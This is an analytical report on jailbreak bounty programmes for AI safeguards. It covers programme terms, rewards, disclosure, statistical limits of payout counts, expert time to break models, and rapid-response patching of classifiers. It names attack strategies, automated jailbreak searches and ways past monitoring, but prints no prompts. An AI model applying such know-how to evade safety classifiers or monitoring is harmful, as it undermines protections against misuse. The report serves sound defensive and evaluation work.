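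Testing the live safeguards comes closest to the situation attackers face. Anthropic's standing programme gives participants free access to a copy of the live system, which removes a cost that might deter them. However, a copy can differ from some of the routes people use to reach the model, as it did when Anthropic's classifiers were missing from its contractor platforms.

The organiser also has to decide how many of those routes to include. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.5 round to one coding application. A narrow scope makes reports easier to reproduce and compare, and it may be sensible if the developer expects the most trouble in that application. But the safeguards may work differently in a chat window, in a coding tool, and in software that other companies build on the model. Anthropic noted that its 2024 test, which involved a chatbot and preset questions, left open how well the classifiers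 would work elsewhere. If a developer can't include every route in the bounty, its own staff can at least check that the same safeguards run on all of them.

The terms should also cover faults in the surrounding software. Anthropic sends reports of misconfigured systems to a separate disclosure process, which makes sense because different people fix them. But some faults could belong in either the bounty or that process. In the 2024 test, an implementation error let through extra text after the classifier had flagged an answer, and this gave participants prohibited material. A developer can reasonably leave such a fault out of its count of classifier failures as long as it reports the fault somewhere.

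### Who may enter

Inviting participants lets the organiser choose skilled people, reduces the risk of giving dangerous material to someone who wants to misuse it, and keeps the number of reports manageable. *AI safety bounties* suggests giving trusted participants access that ordinary users don't have, such as the ability to view a model's internal activations or train it further. This might help them find weaknesses much faster than an outsider could. Their success rate would therefore overstate how easily an ordinary user could break in, but it would be more reassuring if they failed than if an ordinary user did.

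Open entry brings in people and methods that the organiser wouldn't have thought of, but it also brings in more poor reports. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a study of bug bounties for ordinary software, lists duplicate and invalid submissions among their main burdens, and AI has made this worse. GitHub, the code-hosting company, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. The software project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 because of unreliable reports, many of them AI-generated, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. With jailbreaks, staff may also have to read dangerous answers to decide whether a report is valid.

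A compromise is to make the paid programme invitation-only and keep a separate route for anyone to report a jailbreak. For ordinary software flaws, the NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit* recommends that organisations clearly signpost their reporting process and tell the finder what they have decided to do. An organisation can do both without paying for every report.

Participants usually need some protection from account bans, because a programme can't work if the developer suspends people for doing what it asked. But suspension is one of the defences that real attackers face. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 300 blocked attempts, and each blocked attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account suspended. An ordinary account has about a 5% chance of lasting that long, whereas a protected participant can make all 300 attempts.

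A successful jailbreak in such a programme therefore makes the whole system look weaker than it is, while a failure to find one is stronger evidence about the classifiers. How much weaker the system looks depends on how easily an attacker can open new accounts. OpenAI's rule that a winning prompt must not trigger moderation doesn't solve this problem, because an attacker may trigger moderation many times while developing the prompt. A better method is to leave the monitoring on and record when it would have suspended each participant, without suspending anyone. The developer can then report how many jailbreaks participants found before and after that point.

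### Rewards

A reward has to be large enough to justify the work, and the amount of work varies widely between models. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that offered $35,000 for a jailbreak that costs $300 to find could quickly run out of money. It would do better to block the cheap attacks first, as the official guidance recommends, and then offer a larger reward for attacks that still work.

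Rewards for jailbreaks are still lower than the top rewards for ordinary security flaws. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak. It pays up to $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional security flaws, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The comparison is imperfect because jailbreaks and security flaws can take different amounts of work to find and do different kinds of damage. But many people who are good at finding one could look for the other instead.

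Some programmes pay only the first person to succeed. This caps the developer's cost and encourages people to report quickly, but it also lowers participants' expected earnings, so skilled people may choose to spend their time elsewhere. Suppose 20 people each have a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak in 50 hours of work, and the reward is $25,000. If the developer pays everyone who finds one, each participant can expect to earn $2,500 on average, or $50 an hour. If it pays only the first, and everyone is equally likely to be first, the average falls to about $1,100, or $22 an hour.

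The rule also limits what the developer learns. In this example the developer should expect two people to find a jailbreak, but it can record at most one winner. Anyone who succeeds later has little reason to report it. Anthropic avoided some of this loss of information in its February 2025 contest by paying all four successful entrants.

Paying every finder lets friends share one technique and each claim the money. Anthropic's standing programme handles this by paying for each *novel* universal jailbreak. The developer then has to decide whether a variation is new, so the terms should explain how it will decide. A small payment for an independent duplicate would encourage people to report techniques that someone else has probably found.

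Partial awards encourage people to report near misses, which can help the developer find where its safeguards are weakest. But the total paid out then no longer shows whether anyone met the main target. OpenAI may grant smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion, so participants don't know what a near miss is worth. A published scale for partial awards would be fairer and make later payout figures easier to understand. A bonus for clear reports may also save staff time. OpenAI offers 15% extra for a reproducible demonstration in its security bounty, according to Clubic.

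### Confidentiality and legal protection

A developer has a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until it has a fix, since publishing the method would help people misuse the model. The dispute is mostly about secrecy after the fix. The terms of Anthropic's standing programme let participants reveal little more than that they are taking part, even after a fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the nondisclosure agreements bounty participants sign protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They point out that a technique may work on several companies' models, and that a participant who has signed with one developer may not be free to warn the others. They propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let participants describe their work in general terms after the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want the agreements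 to explicitly allow participants to inform governments and other affected developers.

Anthropic already uses more open terms for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same technique to other companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. The bounty for biological jailbreaks can pay researchers, but it requires confidentiality. Comparing the number of reports in the two programmes wouldn't show whether confidentiality puts people off, because the pay and the subject also differ.

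Some skilled people may refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement, so the programme misses their attacks. And if participants can't speak publicly, readers can't infer from a lack of public complaints how many jailbreaks the programme found or whether the grading was fair.

Deciding when to allow publication is harder for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit. A developer may believe it has fixed a jailbreak when a close variation still works. In that case, publishing a general description is safer than publishing the prompt, but even a description can help another attacker.

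Some independent testing organisations have their own disclosure rules. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* commits it to warning developers about serious flaws, including universal jailbreaks, before making them public, if the warning is likely to reduce harm. The policy also preserves Transluce's freedom to publish research. It follows AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations that requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy. An organisation with such a policy would probably struggle to sign an agreement that required indefinite silence.

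In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house that would receive reports from anyone, grade them by a common standard, tell all affected developers at once, and publish statistics. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that centre's process, but developers can choose whether to respond.

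Legal protection matters because looking for jailbreaks usually breaks a developer's usage policy. Many companies promise not to pursue people who report security flaws in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, which companies often exclude from their security programmes. The law can add to the uncertainty. The CyberUp Campaign's *The question of defining good faith security research* reports that 80% of cyber security professionals have worried about breaking the law in their work. The campaign wants the UK's Computer Misuse Act to protect people who reasonably believe they have authorisation and to include legal defences for security work in defined circumstances. Its proposals concern security research in general, so they might not help someone who has only breached an AI company's terms.

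A developer can give its own participants written permission without waiting for new laws. The permission should name the systems, accounts and kinds of testing it covers, and the developer should promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. The permission can't cover other people's property. OpenAI requires participants in its Safety Bug Bounty to follow the terms of any outside service connected to the model and, according to ITPro, to use only their own test accounts as the victims of an attack.

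### Records to keep

Total hours are much more useful with a breakdown by person. A hundred people working ten hours each and five people working 200 hours each both total 1,000 hours, but if a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of sustained work to develop, only the smaller group could find it. Usage logs are a starting point for estimating each person's hours, but they don't include work done away from the system. In its 2024 test, Anthropic paid participants $50 for each survey about their hours and told them that the payment didn't depend on their answer, which removed one reason to exaggerate.

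Failed attempts are worth keeping because the developer can rerun them after changing the safeguards. They also show whether people tried many different ideas or repeated the same one. The organiser should keep the scores of near misses, so that someone can later count how many reports would have passed under a different rule. It should also record rejected reports, with the reason for each rejection. Anthropic excluded 28 reports from its 2024 analysis as "not applicable", and a reader would want to know why.

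Duplicate reports are worth keeping, even though they take staff time and reveal nothing new about how to patch the model, because they help show how many techniques remain undiscovered. If ten people independently report ten different techniques, many more are probably waiting to be found, which is less likely if all ten report the same one. The developer should give every report its own identifier, as the official guidance suggests, and record the date, the version of the safeguards, and whether the finders had been in contact with each other.

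### What a published result must state

- Which model and safeguards people attacked, by which routes, and whether anything changed during the test.
- How often those safeguards block harmless requests.
- Who could enter, how many people actually took part, and how many hours each of them spent.
- What special access or feedback they had, and whether they were safe from account bans.
- The number of questions, the detail required, the number of tries, and whether one prompt had to answer everything.
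- Who graded the answers, and whether participants could appeal.
- The rewards on offer, and whether only the first finder could win.
- The number of full successes, partial successes, duplicates and rejected reports, along with the best attempt that fell short.
- What participants may say in public, and when.

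## Reading a count of payouts

When a developer publishes both the number of jailbreaks found and the hours spent searching, readers can calculate a discovery rate in finds per hour. This rate gives a rough idea of what people outside the programme might find. But the rounds with published results have each produced at most one universal jailbreak, so their discovery rates are very uncertain.

### From hours to a discovery rate

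The simplest approach is to assume that every hour of search has the same small chance of producing a jailbreak, no matter who is searching or what has happened before. The number of jailbreaks found then follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If searchers find *r* jailbreaks per hour on average, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), where e is about 2.718.

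In Anthropic's 2024 test of its prototype classifiers, participants spent over 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, but the rate of finds could still be above zero. At one find per 1,000 hours, a 3,000-hour search would produce three on average, and the chance of finding none would be e^(−3), or about 5%. A higher rate would make finding none even less likely, so one per 1,000 hours is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Dividing three by the number of hours gives this bound for any search that finds nothing.

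The number of hours is also uncertain. Anthropic's mean estimate of 4,720 hours lowers the bound to about one per 1,600 hours, and the ends of its confidence interval give about one per 1,100 hours and one per 2,500 hours.

In the public challenge of February 2025, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. That is the best estimate of the rate, but the two-sided 95% interval runs from about one per 660 hours to one per 146,000. The ends differ by a factor of 220 because a single find could easily result from good luck when the true rate is low or bad luck when it is high.

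The two results are consistent. If testers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they would find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The rules and the classifiers differed between the two tests, but chance alone could explain why only one produced a universal jailbreak.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a find. Four entrants cleared all eight levels of the public challenge. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline. The table shows the model's estimate for each way of counting, with one-sided bounds where the count is zero. The last column shows what each rate would imply for 20,000 hours of effort outside the programme.

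| What counts as a find | Finds | Hours | 95% bounds on the rate | Average finds in 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 test, universal jailbreaks | 0 | 3,000 | At most one per 1,000 hours | 0 to 20 |
| 2024 test, with the mean estimate of hours | 0 | 4,720 | At most one per 1,600 hours | 0 to 13 |
| 2025 challenge, the universal technique | 1 | 3,700 | One per 146,000 hours to one per 660 | 0.1 to 30 |
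| 2025 challenge, the borderline one as well | 2 | 3,700 | One per 15,300 hours to one per 510 | 1.3 to 39 |
| 2025 challenge, everyone who cleared all levels | 4 | 3,700 | One per 3,400 hours to one per 360 | 6 to 55 |

So a programme in which nobody found anything in 3,000 hours is compatible with outsiders making an average of 20 finds in 20,000 hours. If that were the average, there would be about a one in 20 chance of at least 28 finds.

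The programme would need 60,000 hours without a find to bring the upper bound down to one expected find. In general, it needs three times as many hours as the outsiders spend. No published human test of a jailbreak safeguard described here comes close to 60,000 hours.

### Where the calculation fails

An expert can achieve far more in an hour than a beginner. FAR.AI's tests give some idea of the difference, although they count attacks rather than hours. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the results of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. On Grok 4.5, the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided ones 385. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. If each jailbreak counted was one of those attacks, an expert-guided attack was about 12 times as likely to succeed as a random one on Grok and 26 times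 as likely on Gemini.

Suppose experts contributed only 300 of the 3,000 hours in a bounty programme, and the other participants had almost no chance of success. The other 2,700 hours add nothing to the evidence about experts, so the upper bound for experts is one find per 100 hours. If experts also make up a tenth of the outside effort, the bound for 20,000 outside hours is still 20 finds. If everyone outside is an expert, it rises to 200. Total hours are therefore a safe basis for comparison only if participants and outsiders have a similar mix of skills.

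The model also assumes that the chance of a find stays the same, but people learn which topics set off a classifier, and in an open contest they may pick up ideas from each other. In February 2025, nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, and then four entrants did in the last two. If each of the four had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing in the last two would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%.

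There are possible explanations besides learning. Participants had to pass eight levels, which takes time even with a good technique, and Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day, which may have attracted more serious effort. Whichever explanation is right, the week's average understates how often people were succeeding by the end. An attacker who continues for months may succeed at that later, higher rate.

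Automated tools make hours even harder to compare. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report published in The Indian Express, describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) who used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of questions until its safeguards failed. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If someone leaves such a program running overnight, a survey of working hours would count only the time they spent on it themselves, perhaps ten minutes.

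Computing time is also an unreliable measure of how thorough a search was. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, yet AISI's testers often needed only hours to find one in the cyber domain. OpenAI says that better attacking models now achieve more with the same computing, so the 200,000 GPU-hours it reports for part of its search on GPT-6 Astra could represent a more thorough search than the one on GPT-5.6.

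For automated attacks, a more useful figure is the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance, at least one will succeed about 10% of the time in 100 attempts, and almost always in 10,000. In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI let attacking models adapt over several turns and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt within the attacker's budget. The test did not include Astra's production safeguards, so the result describes only one layer of protection.

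Patching during a programme also makes it unclear which hours to count. In the earlier example, 1,000 hours were divided among ten versions of the safeguards. If nobody finds anything, pooling all the hours gives an upper bound of one find per 333 hours, while counting only the hours on the current version gives one per 33. The first bound is reasonable if the changes were small, and the second if they replaced most of the system. Readers can't tell which to use if the developer publishes only the total hours.

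Finally, some programmes pay only the first person to succeed. Suppose the first success comes after 1,000 hours, and participants then spend another 2,700 hours with no reward for reporting what they find. Dividing one success by 3,700 hours makes the safeguards look almost four times as strong as the evidence supports. The calculation should include hours after the first payout only if participants could still earn something for a report.

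### Why a count may be low

A low count can mean that the safeguards are strong. It can also mean that few people tried hard, that the terms excluded most successful attacks, or that the reward was too small to attract the people who could have won it. These explanations predict different things about the rest of the programme's records:

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | Skilled people worked for a long time, tried varied methods, and got few answers even under a looser rule |
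| Low effort | Many people signed up, but few were active or stayed for more than a few hours |
| Strict terms | Many reports failed by one question, or staff rejected them on a technicality |
| Low pay | Skilled people declined or left early, and participation rose when the reward did |

A count of payouts can have more than one explanation. In the 2024 test, fewer than half of the 405 people invited became active. If the active participants accounted for nearly all of the estimated hours, they averaged about 26 hours each over two months. That is a lot of unpaid work for a volunteer, but a small fraction of a full-time job. The strict terms probably also explain part of the result, because several reports succeeded on most of the questions. A developer could show how many people made a sustained attempt by publishing the hours per person, without naming anyone.

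The best check on effort is to have the same people use the same methods on a system with known weaknesses. If they break it quickly, a lack of skill is unlikely to explain their failure on the stronger system. FAR.AI made this kind of comparison for its leaderboard by running the same search on four models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 249 on Gemini, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the methods worked on Grok and Gemini, the two zeros are evidence that the other models have stronger safeguards against those methods.

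The 1,500 failed attacks are weaker evidence about other methods. FAR.AI built them from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out. Someone with a new technique could still succeed.

### How long an expert needs

Testers can report how long a skilled person took to find a jailbreak instead of how many were found. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique that got the system to answer biological misuse requests. The second took more than seven hours and required a new technique. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

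A count would not have shown this difference, because AISI found a universal jailbreak in both systems, as it had in every system it had tested. The time experts need to find a jailbreak is a useful measure even when testers always succeed. It also reduces the problem of unequal hours if the same team tests each system.

But one search per system is a very small sample. If search times varied as the Poisson model assumes, a single success after seven hours would be compatible with an average anywhere from about two hours to about 280. Even if the two systems were equally strong, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first in about one comparison in 41, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. A public technique broke the first system while the second required a new one, which is better evidence that the second was stronger.

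The time experts need to break a model also depends on the subject. AISI found that a single model could take much longer to break on biological misuse than on other topics, so a developer that reports only its time for biology is describing one of the most heavily defended areas. The developer also can't assume that a more capable successor will take longer to break. In data from a public contest, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² of 0.097, where 1 would mean a perfect fit).

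According to the report in The Indian Express, AISI's testers more recently took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The seven hours in the earlier comparison were for biology rather than cybersecurity, so the two times don't show whether safeguards had become weaker.

Expert time works as a measure only if testers also report failed searches. If two searches succeed after five hours each and a third fails after 40, the successes average five hours, but the three searches took 50 hours in total, or 25 hours per find. Testers should also state what tools and access they had, because tools improve and a shorter time may reflect a better attacker rather than weaker safeguards. Repeating the test on an older system would help separate the two.

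AISI expects a beginner to need far longer than its experts did. Expert time is therefore a poor estimate of how long an ordinary user would need, but a more reasonable one for a well-funded group that can hire specialists. Even for that group, it covers only the time to discover a technique. Someone who receives a finished one may need only a few minutes to use it.

### What an unclaimed reward shows

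An unclaimed reward is evidence of how much it costs to find a qualifying jailbreak. If someone could find one with $10,000 worth of work, a $50,000 reward would earn them a $40,000 profit. If nobody claims the reward for a long time, finding a jailbreak probably costs more than $50,000. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter developed this kind of reasoning for ordinary software in the early 2000s, when he proposed measuring a system's security by the market price of a new vulnerability.

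The argument holds only if capable people know about the reward, are allowed to compete for it, and expect to be paid. Suppose a researcher is confident of finding a jailbreak eventually but thinks they have only a one in five chance of being first with a report that the developer accepts. A $50,000 reward is then worth $10,000 to that researcher, so if they don't pursue it, that shows only that the search would cost them more than $10,000. In an invitation-only programme, this minimum cost applies only to the people invited.

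The 2024 test paid out about $20 per estimated hour, and the February 2025 challenge about $15. Many participants could presumably have earned more elsewhere, so curiosity and reputation probably mattered to them too. A claimed reward is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would pay. At $100 an hour, the 3,700 hours spent on the public challenge would have cost $370,000, while the prize for a universal jailbreak was $20,000.

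Someone who already has a working jailbreak may also value it at more than the reward, for instance because it supports a profitable criminal business. An unclaimed reward is therefore much weaker evidence about whether anyone already has a jailbreak than about how hard it is to find a new one.

A developer could measure the cost more precisely by raising the reward in steps until someone claims it. If nobody claims it at $25,000 or $50,000 but someone does at $100,000, the cost for that group is probably between $50,000 and $100,000. This works only if the developer announces when the reward has been claimed and keeps each amount on offer long enough for people to do the work. Participants who expect an increase may hold back a finished report, although they risk losing the reward to someone else.

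FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* directly estimates that finding an attack costs $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 in the cyber domain alone, and more than $14,000 for the two strongest models. FAR.AI warns that these figures reflect the use of its own tools and aren't market prices. The low figures are more conclusive, because finding a jailbreak for $58 proves that it can be done at that price, while spending $14,000 without success doesn't rule out a cheaper method.

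OpenAI's rewards show how hard it is to compare prices across programmes. Since November 2026, the company has offered up to $172,000 for a security flaw, including bonuses. According to Pogorelec, the base reward is up to $100,000 for an exceptional flaw and ordinarily up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT. The $50,000 reward for a universal biological jailbreak is therefore less than a third of the maximum for a security flaw, but well above the usual base reward for a critical one.

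The gap in rewards doesn't show that jailbreaks are easier to find, because a company also sets rewards according to how much damage a flaw could do and how much it wants the report. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* says an earlier increase in the top security reward, from $20,000 to $100,000, reflects the company's commitment to rewarding high-impact research. That is a reason to pay more for important flaws, whether or not they are hard to find. All of these amounts are also maximums. Comparing how hard the two kinds of flaw are to find would require knowing how long each reward had gone unclaimed and how many people had tried to win it.

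### Did the safeguards hold in February 2025?

In its account of the public challenge, Anthropic emphasises that the system resisted attack for five of the seven days, and concludes that the classifiers can help reduce risk, especially when combined with other measures. A critic can call the same contest a failure, since volunteers broke the safeguards within a week, and within five days of Anthropic first offering money. HackerOne, which helped run the contest, says that participants exposed areas Anthropic needed to re-examine and also confirmed where the protections worked.

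Anthropic has a reasonable case that the safeguarded model was hard to break. The 339 participants it counted each spent about 11 hours on average and exchanged almost 900 messages with the model. Only four entrants cleared every level, even though the grader gave them feedback and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged. However, nobody attacked the same model without classifiers under the same rules, so the contest doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the classifiers.

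The number of days is the least informative part of the result, because it depends on how many people took part. Ten people working 40 hours a week would spend 3,700 hours in about nine weeks, which is realistic for a determined group. Their chances of success would depend on their skill, and if they were attacking a live product, they would also have to avoid suspension and cope with patches.

The critic is right that the safeguards were breakable. If a developer's safety argument requires that no universal jailbreak exists, finding one refutes it, however many hours the search took. An argument that requires only that finding one takes a lot of work can still hold, but the contest can't measure precisely how much. The count also depended on the closing date, and would have been zero for the same safeguards if Anthropic had ended the contest after five days.

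## Patching an attack from a few examples

A jailbreak report usually gives the developer one technique and a handful of prompts that use it. A classifier trained on those prompts alone may block little more than near copies of them, while anyone who has the technique can apply it to many other requests. Rapid response is a way of adapting a safeguard to a new jailbreak from only one or a few examples.

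*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method and introduced a public benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to test it. The paper argued that developers should prepare to repair their defences quickly, because no known defence stopped every jailbreak and outsiders had broken some of the best within hours of release. Anthropic has since included rapid response in its plan to keep its models from helping with biological, chemical and similar weapons, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

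### The steps of a patch

1. Confirm that the jailbreak obtains prohibited answers.
2. Use a language model to write many variants that apply the same technique to other harmful requests. This step is known as proliferation.
3. Train or adjust a classifier on the variants together with harmless requests.
4. Reset the blocking threshold, which is the score above which the system blocks a request.
5. Test the new version on attacks and harmless requests that were not in the training data.
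6. Deploy it.

The third step includes harmless requests because, if an unusual style appears only in attacks during training, the classifier can learn to block the style itself. The fourth step allows a fair comparison of the old and new versions. Suppose the old classifier blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and the new one blocks 2% at the same threshold. Some of the new version's apparent improvement on attacks comes from blocking more of everything. The developer can raise the threshold until the new version also blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, then count the attacks that still get through.

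### The 2024 experiment

Peng and colleagues tested six published attack strategies (PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher) on GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with the input classifier Llama Guard 2 in front of each model. They left out many-shot jailbreaking on GPT-4o because it never worked.

For each strategy, they prepared attacks on 100 harmful requests to supply training examples, and on another 100 to test the patch. A second test set used 100 further requests and an altered version of each strategy, to imitate attackers who modify a technique after a developer blocks it. A language model then tried 1,000 times per strategy to write variants of the training examples. Each time, it summarised how an example worked and imitated it for a different harmful request.

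The researchers compared five ways of turning the examples and variants into a patch:

| Method | Making the patch | Handling a new request |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A language model writes a text pattern for each known attack, and revises it if it misses the attack or matches harmless requests | The system blocks any request that matches a pattern |
| Guard fine-tuning | The developer trains the input classifier further on known attacks and an equal number of harmless requests, then resets the threshold | The system blocks requests that score above the threshold |
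| Embeddings | A model converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple statistical classifier learns to separate attacks from harmless requests | The system blocks requests that fall on the attack side |
| Few-shot guard | The developer stores the known attacks without any training | The input classifier sees the five most similar stored attacks alongside the request |
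| Defence prompt | A language model writes a short reminder for each known attack, and revises it until the target model refuses the attack but still answers a harmless request | The system adds the reminder for a similar known attack, and the target model decides whether to answer |

Guard fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the first test set and more than 15-fold on the altered strategies. Regular expressions cut the rate more than 15-fold on the first test set. However, regular expressions and embeddings lost much more of their effect on the altered strategies than guard fine-tuning did, probably because they depend more on how a prompt is worded.

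All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, though Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. Guard fine-tuning caused the smallest increase. The researchers measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, which also supplied the harmless training examples. Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat before, so fine-tuning on it may partly explain the small increase. A company with different users could see more false positives.

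### What the generated variants add

Most of the benefit of guard fine-tuning came from the variants. The average attack success rate across both test sets was 12% without them and about 1.3% with the maximum number. When the researchers used fewer variants, they repeated prompts to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from more varied examples rather than more training.

Variants helped the other methods less. They roughly halved attack success against regular expressions and embeddings, and barely improved the defence prompt. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants also helped guard fine-tuning, reducing attack success by about 40%, though some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. A developer with limited time would probably gain more from writing more variants than from finding the best model to write them.

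Someone should still check the variants, because Peng and colleagues found many that did not work as intended. One was meant to be a request for instructions on making a bomb from household items, but was instead a request for a device to warn a community in an emergency. If a developer labels that prompt as an attack, the classifier learns to block a harmless request.

### Why altered attacks matter more

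Testing a patch on the original technique shows whether the patch detects that technique in new requests. But attackers will probably change a technique once it stops working, so results on altered strategies are a better guide to how well the patch will work in practice.

If a technique worked 60% of the time before the patch, a 240-fold cut would leave the original technique with a success rate of 0.25%, and a 15-fold cut would leave an altered version with 4%. Someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 5% chance of at least one success with the original technique, but about a 56% chance with an altered version.

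Developers often publish only the first kind of result. Anthropic said that its June 2026 patch to Fable 5 blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but that figure did not cover altered versions of the technique. Readers would also need the block rate for altered versions, and would need to know who made them and how hard they tried.

The 15-fold cut is probably too optimistic. The researchers chose the alterations and prepared the attacks in advance, so nobody changed an attack after seeing it fail on the patched system. An attacker who can do that needs to find only one alteration that works.

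An average can hide such an alteration. An average success rate of 1.3% over six strategies, each in an original and an altered form, could mean that all twelve versions work 1.3% of the time, or that eleven never work and one works almost 16% of the time. An attacker who found that one would have a useful technique.

The factor of 240 also depends on very few successful attacks after the patch. The first test set contained about 1,700 combinations of request, strategy and model. If half of those attacks worked before the patch, a 240-fold reduction would leave only three or four that still worked. Another three or four would have halved the factor to 120. That would still be a large improvement, but small differences between such factors are weak evidence of which patch is better.

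The patch had at least one example of every strategy in both test sets. The experiment therefore provides evidence about reported techniques and their close variants, but not about unrelated jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

### Finding the attack in time

Rapid response can start only after the developer learns of an attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise harmful answers after sending them, even if checking them beforehand would be too slow or expensive. In their experiment, they used another language model to classify which attacks had succeeded. On a live product, the developer may not notice an attack that also evades the monitoring unless someone reports it.

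A bounty programme can test this assumption. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on participants' sessions to see how well they identified people who got past the real-time defences. If participants find ten jailbreaks and monitoring flags eight of them, the estimated detection rate is 80%, at least for people who attack in the same way as the participants.

Even an immediate patch can't undo harm from an answer that someone has already received. Peng and colleagues therefore considered rapid response better suited to harms that require many exchanges, and possibly inadequate where a single answer can cause great damage. They also noted that rapid response is helped when people use a new technique for minor misbehaviour first, since the developer may then see it before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

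Anthropic based its main analysis of weapons risks on people who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It provisionally left out shorter exchanges, but acknowledged that someone might quickly get a useful plan and then carry it out without the model. Rapid response offers much less protection in that case.

Some jailbreaks may also have no quick fix. Anthropic distinguishes adjustments to its classifiers from new defences or changes to the system's design, which take much longer. It chooses between them by considering how widely known the jailbreak is, how much useful information it yields, what the fix requires, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, the lack of a quick fix is another reason to raise a jailbreak's score.

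### Updating classifiers as attacks change

A classifier can become less effective even if nobody targets it specifically. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

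They then retrained it every week on new requests, using the classifier's own judgments as labels. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless requests, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Human labels gave the same result. But when they started with only one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained version missed 2.7% of jailbreaks even when it was allowed to block more harmless requests, compared with 0.2% for a version that kept receiving human labels.

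The method worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly in 2023, so a classifier from one week could usually recognise the next week's attacks. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier or try to avoid it. They studied only single-message jailbreaks written by hand.

The mix of requests may have made self-training look easier than it would be on a live product. About one in six requests in the study's data was a jailbreak. Suppose the real share is one in 10,000, and a classifier catches nearly all jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag about 100 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless requests. About ten in eleven flagged requests would be harmless, so the developer would need people or a second system to check them before using them as training examples of jailbreaks.

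To find completely new techniques, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor. When a model gave a harmful answer, the monitor tried the suspected jailbreak on ten other prohibited requests to check whether it worked on several kinds of harm. The monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks even with a 1% false-positive rate, so it was less accurate than the retrained classifier on familiar attacks. But it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the classifier missed, which makes it useful for finding candidates for human review.

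In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small classifier to detect requests unlike those in its training data and update itself on them. To show why a fixed classifier might need such updates, they tested Llama Guard, which blocked 72% of plainly harmful requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same requests when rewritten with three attack methods. Their own system needed a median of two training updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, compared with four for an updated version of Llama Guard. The slowest case took 38 updates. An update is a step in training, so these figures don't measure how many hours a developer would need.

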